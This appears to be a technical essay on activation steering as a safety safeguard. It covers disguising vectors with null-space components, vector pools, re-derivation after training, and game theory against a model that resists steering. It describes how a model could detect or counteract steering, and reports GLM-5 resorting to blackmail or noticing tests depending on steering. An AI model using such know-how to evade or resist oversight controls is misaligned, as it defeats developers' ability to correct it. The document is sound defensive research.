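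Suppose the logits of the toy model depend only on the first two of its three numbers. Then *n* = (0, 0, 1) is in the null space, and the vectors (2, −1, 0), (2, −1, 3) and (2, −1, −50) all change the output in the same way. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.60, but the first and last are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors non-identifiable because nobody can work out from the outputs alone which of these vectors the operator added.

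In a real model the condition is harder to meet. *J* changes with the prompt, so *n* has to be in its null space for every prompt the model will receive. *n* must also have no effect on later tokens, which depend on the activations of earlier ones. The equation also leaves out an error that grows roughly with the square of the strength.

The size of the null space is also uncertain. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated it from activations recorded on 200 prompts, rather than from *J*. They counted the independent directions in which the activations varied noticeably and treated the rest as null. They found between 57 and 63 such directions among the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and between 116 and 139 among the 2,048 of Qwen2.5-3B.

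But steering along a direction can affect the output even if activations rarely vary in that direction. Also, with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 200 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked unused in any case. The paper's percentages don't match its formula either. It gives the null space as about 94% of the dimensions in Llama and 86–88% in Qwen, but its counts imply more than 98% for Llama and about 93–94% for Qwen.

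### Did the steering change behaviour at all?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a vector *v* from 50 contrastive pairs at the middle layer. They added random perpendicular directions to *v* and used automatic classifiers to score the model's answers for the trait. They compared the scores from steering with *v* and with the altered vector using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

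With ten random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 50 directions, three of the ten model-trait combinations exceeded the threshold, the highest at 0.29. In another test on different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's *d* divides by the spread of the scores, so greater variance alone would make *d* smaller.

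The values in the main test may also be low because the random directions were small compared with *v*. They had a length of 1, and if *v* is a raw difference between activations, it could be much longer, as such differences often are.

The second test compared *v* with a vector from a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by less than 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (similarity −0.54), but the scores differed by only 0.19.

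A weak effect would explain this more easily than the interpretation of Venkatesh and Kurapath, who take it as striking evidence that very different vectors can do the same thing. If both vectors have a length of 1, the second consists of −0.54 times the first plus 0.84 times some perpendicular direction. For the second vector to have the same effect as the first, the perpendicular part must cancel the backward push and also supply the whole forward push. The perpendicular direction would therefore have to be about 1.54 / 0.84 = 1.8 times as effective as the first vector.

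Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive, so unless the researchers fix the sign, the method can return a vector or its exact opposite. Opposite vectors should push behaviour in opposite directions, so if the sign made little difference to the scores, the steering was probably weak.

The paper states that its vectors reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction. But its tables of trait scores compare steered answers only with each other, so they don't show how large the shift was.

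One table does include the unsteered model, and its results count against the idea that the random additions were in the null space. It reports the distances between logits under different conditions, this time with random additions of the same length as *v*. If these additions had no effect on the output, steering with *v* and steering with the altered vector would give nearly the same logits. Instead, the distance between the two sets of logits was 0.54 to 1.05 times the distance between those with *v* and those without steering.

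Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that replacing *v* with an unrelated random vector moved the logits further than adding a random vector to it. Adding moved them 0.67–0.73 times as far as replacing in Qwen, and 0.47–0.68 times as far in Llama. If every direction affected the output equally, geometry alone would predict a ratio of about 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, whereas replacing a vector of length 1 with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by √2. Qwen's results can therefore be explained without any null space. Llama's ratios are somewhat lower, which is weak evidence that some directions affect the output less.

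The mathematics is sound, but the experiments don't show that random additions are harmless. These additions may leave a trait score almost unchanged while altering the output in other ways, and a developer would have to check for those changes as well.

### What an added component hides

Even a perfect null-space component would protect less than it appears to, because it disguises the vector's numerical value without changing its effect on the output. A response that counteracts this effect would work against *v* and every disguised version of it, so a million such versions would count as one vector in the earlier table of draws.

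The disguise may even make the steering easier to detect. The null space describes only effects on the output, so *n* can still be visible in the layers between the injection and the output. If the model's reaction to *n* is not exactly zero on some prompts, information about *n* can reach the text.

Directions with little normal variation are particularly risky because a push stands out most there. These are the directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath treat as null. In the earlier signal-to-noise example, the toy vector (2, −1, 0) had a ratio of 1.41α. If the third number had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, and the developer added 0.5 to the vector there, the ratio would rise to √(2 + 0.25/0.01) = 5.2α. At α = 1, a detector that had the full vector and a false-alarm rate of 1% would then catch the steering more than 99% of the time, up from 18%.

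A random component makes it harder to identify a vector by comparing it with a list. But following Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the model has the original vector and a description of how the developer disguises it. Only the random component remains secret, and the model doesn't need it to counteract the effect.

### How many different vectors a pool contains

The cosine similarities between vectors give a rough measure of how varied a pool is. For *m* vectors of length 1, in which every pair has the same similarity ρ, the effective number of vectors is

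*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ²)

The effective number is *m* when all the vectors are perpendicular (ρ = 0) and 1 when they are identical (ρ = 1). When the similarities differ from pair to pair, the effective number is *m*² divided by the sum of the squares of all entries in the full table of similarities, including each vector's similarity with itself.

Large pools don't help much if their members are alike:

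| Similarity between vectors (ρ) | Effective number for 8 vectors | Effective number for 1,000 vectors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The effective number of vectors can't exceed 1/ρ², where ρ is the similarity between each pair, however many vectors the developer adds. Slightly rewording the same prompts therefore adds little to the pool if the resulting vectors are nearly parallel. The two vectors in *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness* have a similarity of about 0.5, so they count as about 1.6 vectors.

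Adding several vectors at once can reduce the variety. Suppose a developer has eight vectors with a pairwise similarity of 0.3 and adds a random four of them with equal weights. The 70 possible selections give 6.1 bits of randomness, compared with 3 bits for drawing a single vector. But any two selections usually share some vectors, and summing also reinforces what all eight have in common. Two selections that share two vectors have a similarity of 0.82. The effective number of distinct vectors is only about 1.5 across all 70 selections, compared with 4.9 when the eight are drawn singly. Mixing may make the steering more consistent from one conversation to the next, but this consistency comes from the reduced variety.

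The measure can also be far too high, because it counts differences that have no effect on behaviour. If we make eight versions of a vector of length 1, each with its own perpendicular random component of length 1, any two versions have a similarity of 0.5, so the pool counts as 2.9 vectors. If the random components are twice as long, the similarity drops to 0.2 and the count rises to 6.3. But if all the random components are in the null space, all eight versions have the same effect on behaviour.

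A better approach is to measure the changes that the vectors cause later in the network. The developer runs the same prompts with and without each vector, records the difference in a late layer or in the logits, and applies the formula to those differences. Null-space components would not appear in the logit differences, so the eight disguised versions would count as one.

This correction can be large. In the version of Gemma that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering, the changes that 18 concept vectors caused at the last layer had a similarity of about 0.75 with their average. If these changes were spread evenly around that average, the 18 vectors would count as only about three. That model had learned to turn many vectors into one signal, so other models may preserve more of the differences between vectors.

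Forcing vectors apart can make them less effective. When Sinii and colleagues required new vectors to be perpendicular to one that already worked, the new ones performed worse. Another option is to subtract what the vectors have in common. A researcher discussing *Steering Towards Automated Grading Degrades Alignment* did this with two vectors to isolate what each contributed. If eight vectors have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, subtracting their average leaves each with about 42% of its original length. If the shared part is what changes the behaviour, the shortened vectors will do little as a safeguard.

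### Unrelated vectors that changed blackmail rates

A developer can't judge what a vector will do from the prompts that produced it. The clearest warning is *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team, which Joseph Bloom leads. The team repeated Anthropic's steering tests on GLM-5, using a scenario in which the model has a chance to blackmail someone.

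The details here come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary that its publisher labels as AI-generated, so they need some caution. The team steered all layers at once. It used Anthropic's prompts about testing and deployment, and for comparison it made vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to tests or ethics. One pair described a woman placing a book on the bottom or top shelf. The team also checked how well the model did mathematics and used software tools, to make sure that steering hadn't broken the model.

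According to Smith, the book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts about evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, but when steered towards the top shelf, the model never resorted to blackmail and often remarked that the situation was a test. General damage to the model would not easily explain these opposite results.

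The effects of strength were also irregular, and stronger steering didn't always produce more of the same change in behaviour. Some vectors made the model mention tests less often and also made it less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention them. The team also tried two vectors related to a test's purpose, such as whether it was about safety or capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors meant to hide the test. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably revealing real differences between behaviour in tests and elsewhere, but wanted more evidence.

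By contrast, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card passage in which Anthropic's random control vectors had substantially smaller effects than the vector contrasting testing with conversation. The experiments used different models and scenarios, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that a developer can't assume a control vector is neutral just because it was neutral in someone else's model.

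The kind of control vector may also matter. In an informal test in the same discussion of automated grading, a vector of random numbers barely changed a model's trait scores, while vectors related to grading each changed them differently. The book vector comes from a meaningful difference between two sentences, so it is not random. A developer who mixes unrelated vectors into an ensemble as decoys may be adding the kind of vector that changed GLM-5's behaviour.

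### Testing each vector separately

Developers need to test every vector in a pool separately, at the layer and strength where they will use it. If a vector shows no failures in 300 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 1%. Testing eight vectors this way takes 2,400 runs at one layer and one strength. The effects of several vectors don't necessarily add up, so combinations need their own tests, and testing all 70 ways to choose four of the eight vectors would take 21,000 runs.

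Spreading 300 runs over the whole pool would take much less compute, but it would only limit the average failure rate. The average could be 1% even if seven vectors never fail and one fails 8% of the time. If the software keeps one vector for a whole conversation, some conversations will use the weak vector for every risky request.

The tests also have to cover behaviour that the vector isn't supposed to change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* derived a vector from a narrow task and found that it caused misalignment well outside that task. The harmful answers were more coherent and more actionable than those from a comparably fine-tuned model, and the severity varied considerably between models and layers. A vector tested only for its intended effect could therefore introduce a new risk in some of the conversations where it is used.

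### Small components with large effects

Two vectors can be almost parallel and still differ in an important way. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in a steering vector. They defined a loss *L*(*v*) that is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a suitable first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. If the vector changes by a small amount δ, the loss becomes approximately

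*L*(*v* + δ) ≈ *L*(*v*) + *g*ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

where *g* is the slope of the loss and the matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes its curvature. In a direction with high curvature, which Azizi and colleagues call sharp, a small change to the vector can change behaviour a great deal, and the result varies between prompts. In a flat direction, the same change has little effect.

The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentiment, flattery, toxicity and refusals, at three layers each, giving 36 conditions. In each, they estimated the 15 sharpest directions and split the ordinary contrastive vector into a sharp part and the rest. The sharp part accounted for only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. When they steered with this part alone, the model favoured the wrong word on more than half of the inputs in all 36 conditions.

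The rate of this reversal ranged from 53% of inputs, barely above chance, to 100%. It was at least 95% in 12 conditions, all in Qwen or Llama, and was 100% for refusals at every layer in Llama. The main text defines a reversal by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong words under steering. An input for which the unsteered model already preferred the wrong word could therefore count as a reversal, so the figures may overstate the effect of steering.

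Azizi and colleagues then removed the sharp part of the vector. If that part makes up a fraction ε of the squared length, the cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of √(1 − ε) with the original. For ε = 5%, the similarity is 0.975, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Yet the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions in which the researchers tested longer answers.

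A developer should therefore test every vector in a pool, even one with a high cosine similarity to a vector already validated. A slightly different version may have changed the few per cent of the vector that matter most. Azizi and colleagues also report that on three of the four tasks, the ordinary contrastive vector pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers, so a developer should check even the sign of each vector.

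Long random components bring a similar risk. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average 15/4,096, or about 0.4%, of its squared length in the 15 sharpest directions. A random component as long as the steering vector therefore adds little in those directions. One three times as long has nine times the squared length, so it adds about 3.3% of the steering vector's squared length in those directions, which is within the 1–5% range that caused trouble in the experiments.

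A developer could avoid much of this by restricting the random component to flat directions. Azizi and colleagues argue that these lie approximately in the null space of *J*, which makes them better candidates than random directions. The effects of flat directions are small but not zero, and they are consistent across inputs, so they could still add up if the component were long.

### Ensembles as a defence against resistance

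No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model trying to keep its behaviour unchanged finds a secret pool of steering vectors harder to resist than a single vector. The closest evidence is that a model trained to detect vectors from one extraction method missed most vectors from dissimilar methods. This gives a developer some reason to mix methods, but vectors that are harder to detect may not be harder to resist.

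Until someone makes this comparison, a cautious developer would treat the whole pool as one vector in the safety case, whatever its effective number, and use the failure rate of the pool's weakest vector. The developer would not claim that keeping the choice secret lowers this rate. A tested pool is still useful, because a developer who discovers that one vector fails can withdraw it and keep the safeguard running with the others.

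## Re-deriving the vectors at deployment

A developer who prepares steering vectors early risks training the model on them. Engineers may switch the vectors on during a training run, for example, and the model may then adapt to those exact vectors. Re-derivation avoids this by timing. The developer waits until training has ended, writes fresh contrastive pairs and computes new vectors from the finished model. No training can have adapted to vectors that did not exist at the time. (Hua and colleagues worked in the opposite order, steering a fine-tuned model with a vector from before the fine-tuning.)

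The timing argument is correct, but it applies only to the exact vectors derived at deployment. Training may have adapted the model to older vectors, and if a new vector closely resembles them, re-deriving it adds little protection.

### The procedure

The developer first fixes the weights and records a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Developers often store weights at lower numerical precision for deployment, and they have to make this conversion before extracting the vectors because it changes the activations too.

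The next step is to write new prompts, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) illustrates the work involved. It used about 50 pairs per behaviour. Each pair contained two versions of one prompt in a shared template, one with the behaviour expressed and one with it suppressed. The prompts for testing the vectors had to create an opportunity for the behaviour without naming it. A set of test prompts also had to pass two checks. Steering towards a behaviour had to change a judge's score for that behaviour, and this effect had to be at least 1.5 times the largest effect of steering towards one behaviour on the score for another.

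Extraction is quick because, with 50 pairs, the developer runs only 100 short prompts to get one candidate vector per layer. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) filtered such candidates for three Llama models. They rejected any refusal vector that failed to produce refusals when added, changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, or came from the last fifth of the layers.

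The developer then validates the surviving vector at the layer and strength intended for deployment. They keep the prompts, the vector and the validation transcripts in storage that the model's tools cannot reach and that nobody uses for training data. They replace the vector on a schedule, and immediately after a leak or a change to the weights.

### How new is a new vector?

Suppose each pair's difference is a shared vector *v* plus an error specific to that pair. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the differences vary, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of their components. Averaging *n* independent pairs leaves *v* unchanged and reduces the expected squared length of the error to tr(Σ)/*n*. The average therefore has an expected squared length of ‖*v*‖² + tr(Σ)/*n*.

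A second set of *n* pairs gives another estimate, with the same *v* and an independent error. On average, the two errors contribute nothing to the dot product of the estimates, which leaves ‖*v*‖². Dividing by the lengths gives the approximate cosine similarity:

cos ≈ ‖*v*‖² / (‖*v*‖² + tr(Σ)/*n*)

With ‖*v*‖² = 100 and tr(Σ) = 400, the similarity is 100/140 = 0.71 for 10 pairs, 0.93 for 50 pairs and 0.99 for 500. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

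A well-estimated vector is therefore predictable. If the developer uses 10 pairs and an outsider with the model's weights uses 500 pairs of the same kind, their vectors have an expected similarity of 0.84.

Using fewer pairs makes the vector harder to predict but less accurate. The formula's right-hand side is also the share of the estimate's squared length that comes from *v*, and the rest is error. To lower the similarity to 0.5 in this example, the developer would have to use only four pairs, and half of the vector's squared length would then be error.

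The example seems realistic for behaviours that are easy to steer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 datasets on assistant behaviour and personality in Llama 2 7B Chat. A single pair's difference was on average about twice as long as the mean vector for the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Since the lengths varied little within a dataset, these ratios imply that tr(Σ) is about 3 times ‖*v*‖² for the most steerable datasets and at least 15 times for the least steerable.

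| Pairs in each set | Similarity if tr(Σ) = 3‖*v*‖² | Similarity if tr(Σ) = 4‖*v*‖² | Similarity if tr(Σ) = 15‖*v*‖² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

This pattern works against secrecy, because a developer would want to build a safeguard on a behaviour that steers reliably, and those behaviours have the most predictable vectors. Braun also observed directly that vectors for the more steerable datasets settled with fewer pairs.

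For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 to the vector from all 500, and one from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95. The smaller sets were part of the 500, so these figures are higher than they would be for vectors from two independent sets. By the same reasoning as in the formula, a similarity of 0.90 between the 100-pair vector and the full vector corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two independent sets of 100.

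Some prompts need far fewer pairs. When Braun contrasted an explicit instruction to show a behaviour with an instruction to avoid it, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the full vector on most datasets.

### Fresh examples and different prompts

The formula assumes that both sets of pairs come from the same distribution, as when a developer replaces the wording but keeps the template. Experiments that resample examples produce the high similarities it predicts. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds its vectors from sparse autoencoder latents, drew two sets of examples from fixed pools for Gemma 2 2B. The resulting vectors had average similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for flattery, and affected behaviour in almost the same way. The method picked noticeably different connections between latents each time, but averaging removed most of the difference.

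*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled the prompts used to derive refusal vectors in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The similarity between the resulting vectors stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, where it was between 0.7 and 0.8. Resampling reuses many of the same prompts, so vectors derived from entirely new prompts would probably be somewhat less similar.

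Prompts about different subject matter change the vector more. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steers a model's written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from two question sets and from pooled questions had similarities to one another of 0.72 to 0.91. A vector from a third question set matched none of them, but it came from layer 3, much earlier in the network, so the different questions may not explain the mismatch.

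Changing the type of prompt produces the largest differences between vectors. Braun compared seven types, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type clearly steered better than the others. Where one type worked well on a dataset, the others usually did too, with many correlations above 0.8. On individual test prompts, the correlations were much weaker, and some pairs of types had negative ones.

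A developer can therefore get a substantially different vector without losing average effectiveness. But in a cautious safety case, the developer assumes the model knows the scheme, including the type of prompt used. Choosing randomly among seven types adds at most 2.8 bits of uncertainty. Because the vectors agree only weakly on individual prompts, two with the same average effect can also fail in different conversations.

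### Training checkpoints and model versions

Further training also changes the vector, which is the better reason to derive it again. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal vectors of three models during instruction fine-tuning. The vectors drifted steadily from the originals, and the shift was largest early on, for instance after a single pass through the data. Even a short update can therefore make an old vector outdated.

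Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. After each task they extracted the refusal vector again, using the same prompts and layer. The vector moved less when the training also pulled the model's outputs towards those of the original model. Its final similarity to the original vector was then 0.98 rather than 0.74 in Mistral, and 0.995 rather than 0.89 in Llama.

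These figures leave out most of the variation that would come from writing new prompts, because the prompts stayed the same. If the error in the earlier example with 50 pairs were combined with the change in Mistral, the similarity would be about 0.93 × 0.74 = 0.69.

The most important result comes from a Llama model that also trained on stored examples of refusals. Before the three tasks, removing the refusal vector from its activations eliminated 69% of its refusals on a set of harmful requests. Afterwards, the model refused essentially every request without the intervention, and removing a freshly extracted vector eliminated only 6% of refusals. The fresh vector still had a similarity of 0.83 to the original, so comparing their directions didn't reveal that the fresh one had lost most of its control over refusals. Re-deriving a vector therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work, although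 a vector at another layer might have done better, and the test removed a direction instead of adding one.

Fine-tuning changed these vectors about as much as new questions did, and far less than some changes in prompt type did, although the experiments used different models.

| What differs between the vectors | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Sample of examples, Gemma 2 2B | 0.90–0.97 | *CircuitSteer* |
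| Sample of prompts, post-trained Qwen3-8B (early and middle layers) | 0.7–0.8 | *Beyond Shallow Alignment* |
| Set of questions, Gemma 3 12B | 0.72–0.91 | *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* |
| Type of prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.07–0.86 | Braun |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning, Mistral-7B | 0.72–0.98 | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | 0.83–0.995 | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |

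Post-training changes the directions for some behaviours more than others. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the truthfulness direction was much the same before and after post-training, and a vector from one stage worked on the model from the other. The refusal direction changed, and the vector from before post-training worked poorly on the post-trained model.

Old vectors can still be useful. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extracted one safety direction from the original instruction-tuned model of each family and built it into the weights of many fine-tuned versions. In the Llama family, fine-tuning had lowered safety scores by about 4.9 points on average, and the old direction raised them by about 8.5. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested old and new refusal directions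 on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Fine-tuning can change which layer makes refusal easiest to find. On one main measure, the old direction at the new layer gave the lowest rate of successful attacks.

Vectors trained for mathematics partly show the same effect. Sinii and colleagues took vectors trained on instruction-tuned or mathematical models and added them to base models of the same family. The transferred vectors kept 28% to 74% of the gain that the base models got from their own vectors. A developer who doesn't update a vector can therefore lose much of its benefit, but someone who has only the old vector may still have a good approximation to the new one.

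### Fine-tuning after steering is built into the weights

Glass and colleagues studied what further training does to steering that a developer has built into a model permanently. They worked with five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and steered them in two ways, to suppress refusals and to shorten answers. To suppress refusals, they removed the part of each activation that lies along a refusal direction *d*, a vector of length 1:

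*h*′ = *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*)

In the toy model, if *d* points along (2, −1, 0), the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) becomes (0.5, 1, 1), which is also the result of steering with α = −0.5. This operation removes the activation's entire component along *d*, which varies with the prompt, while ordinary steering adds the same amount for every prompt. A developer can get the same result by editing the weight matrices that write to the residual stream so that they no longer write along *d*. Glass and colleagues edited the three Llama models this way and used a milder version, with a separate strength for each layer, on the other two models.

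They then fine-tuned every weight of the edited models on 262,144 general examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

| Stage | Average refusal rate on harmful requests | Average length of answers, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original models | 90% | 107.8 |
| After steering | 6% | 60.7 |
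| After steering and fine-tuning on examples | 61% | 68.6 |
| After steering and reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

Fine-tuning on examples undid an average of 69% of the steering's effect on refusals, ranging from 44% in Llama 3 8B to 100% in SOLAR-10.7B. The same fine-tuning raised refusals in unedited models only from 90% to 94%. Steered models mostly kept giving shorter answers, perhaps because the training data contained little that favoured long ones, although SOLAR lost that effect too. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data and settings, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning itself undoes less of the steering.

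Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any run. It changed the weights along *d* about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but this change was nearly at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed. The models must have regained their refusals in some other way, which the study does not identify. An assessor who finds the edit still present in the weights therefore can't conclude that the steering still works.

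The study is only indirect evidence about vectors added at run time. Its steering was active throughout fine-tuning, so training could reward any change that restored refusals. Training can't reward changes that counteract a vector added only afterwards. But the same problem could arise if the developer kept training the model with the vector on, using data that favoured the unsteered behaviour.

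Glass and colleagues also did not reapply the steering after fine-tuning. They suspect that the old direction would no longer control the recovered refusals, and they recommend run-time steering where possible because the developer can recompute the vector without risk of degradation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama result suggests that this is too optimistic, since the vector recomputed in that model had little control over refusals.

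The study also did not test steering against an adversary. Nobody trained the models to resist steering, and a behaviour they already had came back as a by-product of ordinary training. That is a reason to re-test after every update, but it doesn't show whether hiding the vector would have helped.

### Keeping the vector fitted and keeping it secret

Re-deriving a vector helps keep it fitted to the current model. Fine-tuning can change the vector's direction, and the best layer for steering can change too. A developer who re-derives the vector and re-tests will notice both changes.

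Re-deriving the vectors contributes much less to secrecy. Fresh prompts make a poor key because they hardly change the vector, even though the developer can choose from endless wordings and replace the prompts at any time. In the earlier example, the vector derived from 50 new pairs of the same type has a similarity of 0.93 to the old one.

A model can also detect a vector without having met that exact vector in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma model detected almost all vectors extracted by methods similar to the one used in its training. Those tests varied the extraction method but not the prompts, so they are only roughly comparable to re-deriving the vectors. Still, they give little reason to expect that a detector trained on earlier vectors would miss re-derived ones.

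In a safety case, re-derivation supports the claim that the developer never trained the model with the exact vector used in deployment, provided the developer's records show when they finalized the weights and wrote the prompts. To claim that the model has not adapted to vectors of that kind, the developer needs results from testing the new vector on a model trained with earlier ones.

### The cost of validating each new vector

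Testing a new vector takes far more computation than deriving it. Deriving a vector from 50 pairs takes 100 short prompts, but each new vector then needs 300 full conversations without a failure to support an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate. Replacing the vector every week would require 15,600 such conversations a year.

The same effort could go into testing a single vector. If 15,600 conversations with one fixed vector showed no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.02% instead of 1%. A developer who replaces the vector weekly gives up that evidence in exchange for whatever secrecy the new vectors add.

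The developer has to run these tests even when the new vector is very similar to the old one, because Azizi and colleagues found that almost parallel vectors can have quite different effects. The developer may therefore do the work of validating a new vector that is still close enough to the old one for an attacker to predict.

Counting a steering vector's failures is a better test than measuring its average effect. In Braun's experiments, the vectors shifted the average answer in the intended direction but made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test prompts (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). A safeguard that behaved this way could pass a test of its average effect and still make some harmful acts more likely.

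Re-deriving the vectors takes more computation if the developer also searches for new layers and strengths. To tune edits with a separate strength for each layer, Glass and colleagues ran 200 trials and measured the side effects of each on 100 harmless prompts. That makes 20,000 prompt evaluations for one behaviour in one model, before any safety testing.

### Models that go on being trained

If a developer keeps updating a model, training has no final end point. Each update changes the hash of the weights, and the developer then needs to at least revalidate the vector. The developer can keep the old vector if it passes. Otherwise, a newly derived one may help, but it also needs testing before use.

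Continued training also weakens the argument from timing. If the model is trained with one vector switched on, it can adapt to that vector, and the next vector will resemble it. At a cosine similarity of 0.93, about 86% of the new vector's squared length lies along the old one. To preserve the benefit of re-deriving the vectors, a developer has to keep them, and the prompts and transcripts that could reveal them, out of training.

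A model with fixed weights may still learn how steering affects its output if it saves notes between conversations or can search earlier work. The hash would stay the same, so the developer would have to check the notes and earlier work separately.

Validation may take longer than a day, so a developer who updates a model daily would have to either delay updates until the tests finish or run steering that nobody has tested on the current weights.

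## What a random draw is worth when its distribution is known

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the distribution is public and only the draw is secret. Hiding the draw then helps only if the model is worse at resisting an unknown draw than a known one. Game theory provides a way to calculate the difference.

### Probabilities that the other side can see

Police who guard a large site can't watch every entrance, and attackers can study the patrols before they choose a target. Attackers soon learn a fixed schedule, so planners draw the schedule at random and assume that attackers will learn the probabilities. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (here, the police) commits to a set of probabilities, and the follower (the attacker) sees them and picks the best reply.

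Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of such a system in August 2007. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe software that schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, from November 2007, dog patrols in the terminals. It starts with estimates of how much each target matters and which types of attacker the police expect. It then calculates the best probabilities and draws a schedule from them. With two checkpoints for three roads, one of which matters little, it might guard the two important roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time.

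These weights can matter more than the number of patrols. In one comparison, three dog units placed with the calculated probabilities scored higher than six placed with equal probabilities. However, the scores came from the same payoff estimates that the software had used to optimise the probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that the estimates were right. Officers also made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment.

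Officers can override the schedule, and the software warns them when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one. Frequent overrides would make the patrols predictable again. Similarly, a developer who often replaced the drawn steering vector with a favourite would make the choice of vector predictable.

In the steering version of the game, the developer is the leader and the model is the follower. A response is anything in the model's computation that tends to keep its behaviour unchanged under steering. The model doesn't have to work out the best response, since training may have produced it by accident. In a cautious safety case, the developer assumes the model has whichever available response is worst for the developer.

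### Two steering options

Suppose a developer has two steering options, A and B. Steering succeeds 40% of the time against a response prepared for the option in use, and 95% of the time against a response prepared for the other.

| Option in use | Success against a response prepared for A | Success against a response prepared for B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | 95% |
| B | 95% | 40% |

A developer who always uses the same option can count on only 40%. If the developer instead uses A with probability *p*, the success rates are

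0.40*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*) = 0.95 − 0.55*p*

against the response prepared for A, and

0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.40 + 0.55*p*

against the response prepared for B. At *p* = 0.5, both are 67.5%. Any other value lowers one of them, and the model can use the corresponding response. With *p* = 0.7, for example, the response prepared for A holds steering to 56.5%.

Hiding an even draw therefore raises the guarantee by 27.5 percentage points, provided that the model's activations don't reveal the draw. If the model identifies the draw in a share *d* of conversations and gets no information about it in the rest, the guarantee falls to (67.5 − 27.5*d*)%. That is 62% if the model identifies one draw in five, and about 54% if it identifies half.

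The success rates are invented, and published comparisons of steering defences don't provide real ones. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, for instance, keeps both the layer and the strength fixed, so it doesn't show how well an attack adapted to one setting would work against another.

### A response that works against both options

The picture changes if the model also has a broad response, which holds steering to 45% under A and 50% under B. Against this response, the success rate is 0.50 − 0.05*p*. An even draw now guarantees only 47.5%. The best choice of *p* is the point where the broad response and the response prepared for B do equally well:

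0.40 + 0.55*p* = 0.50 − 0.05*p*

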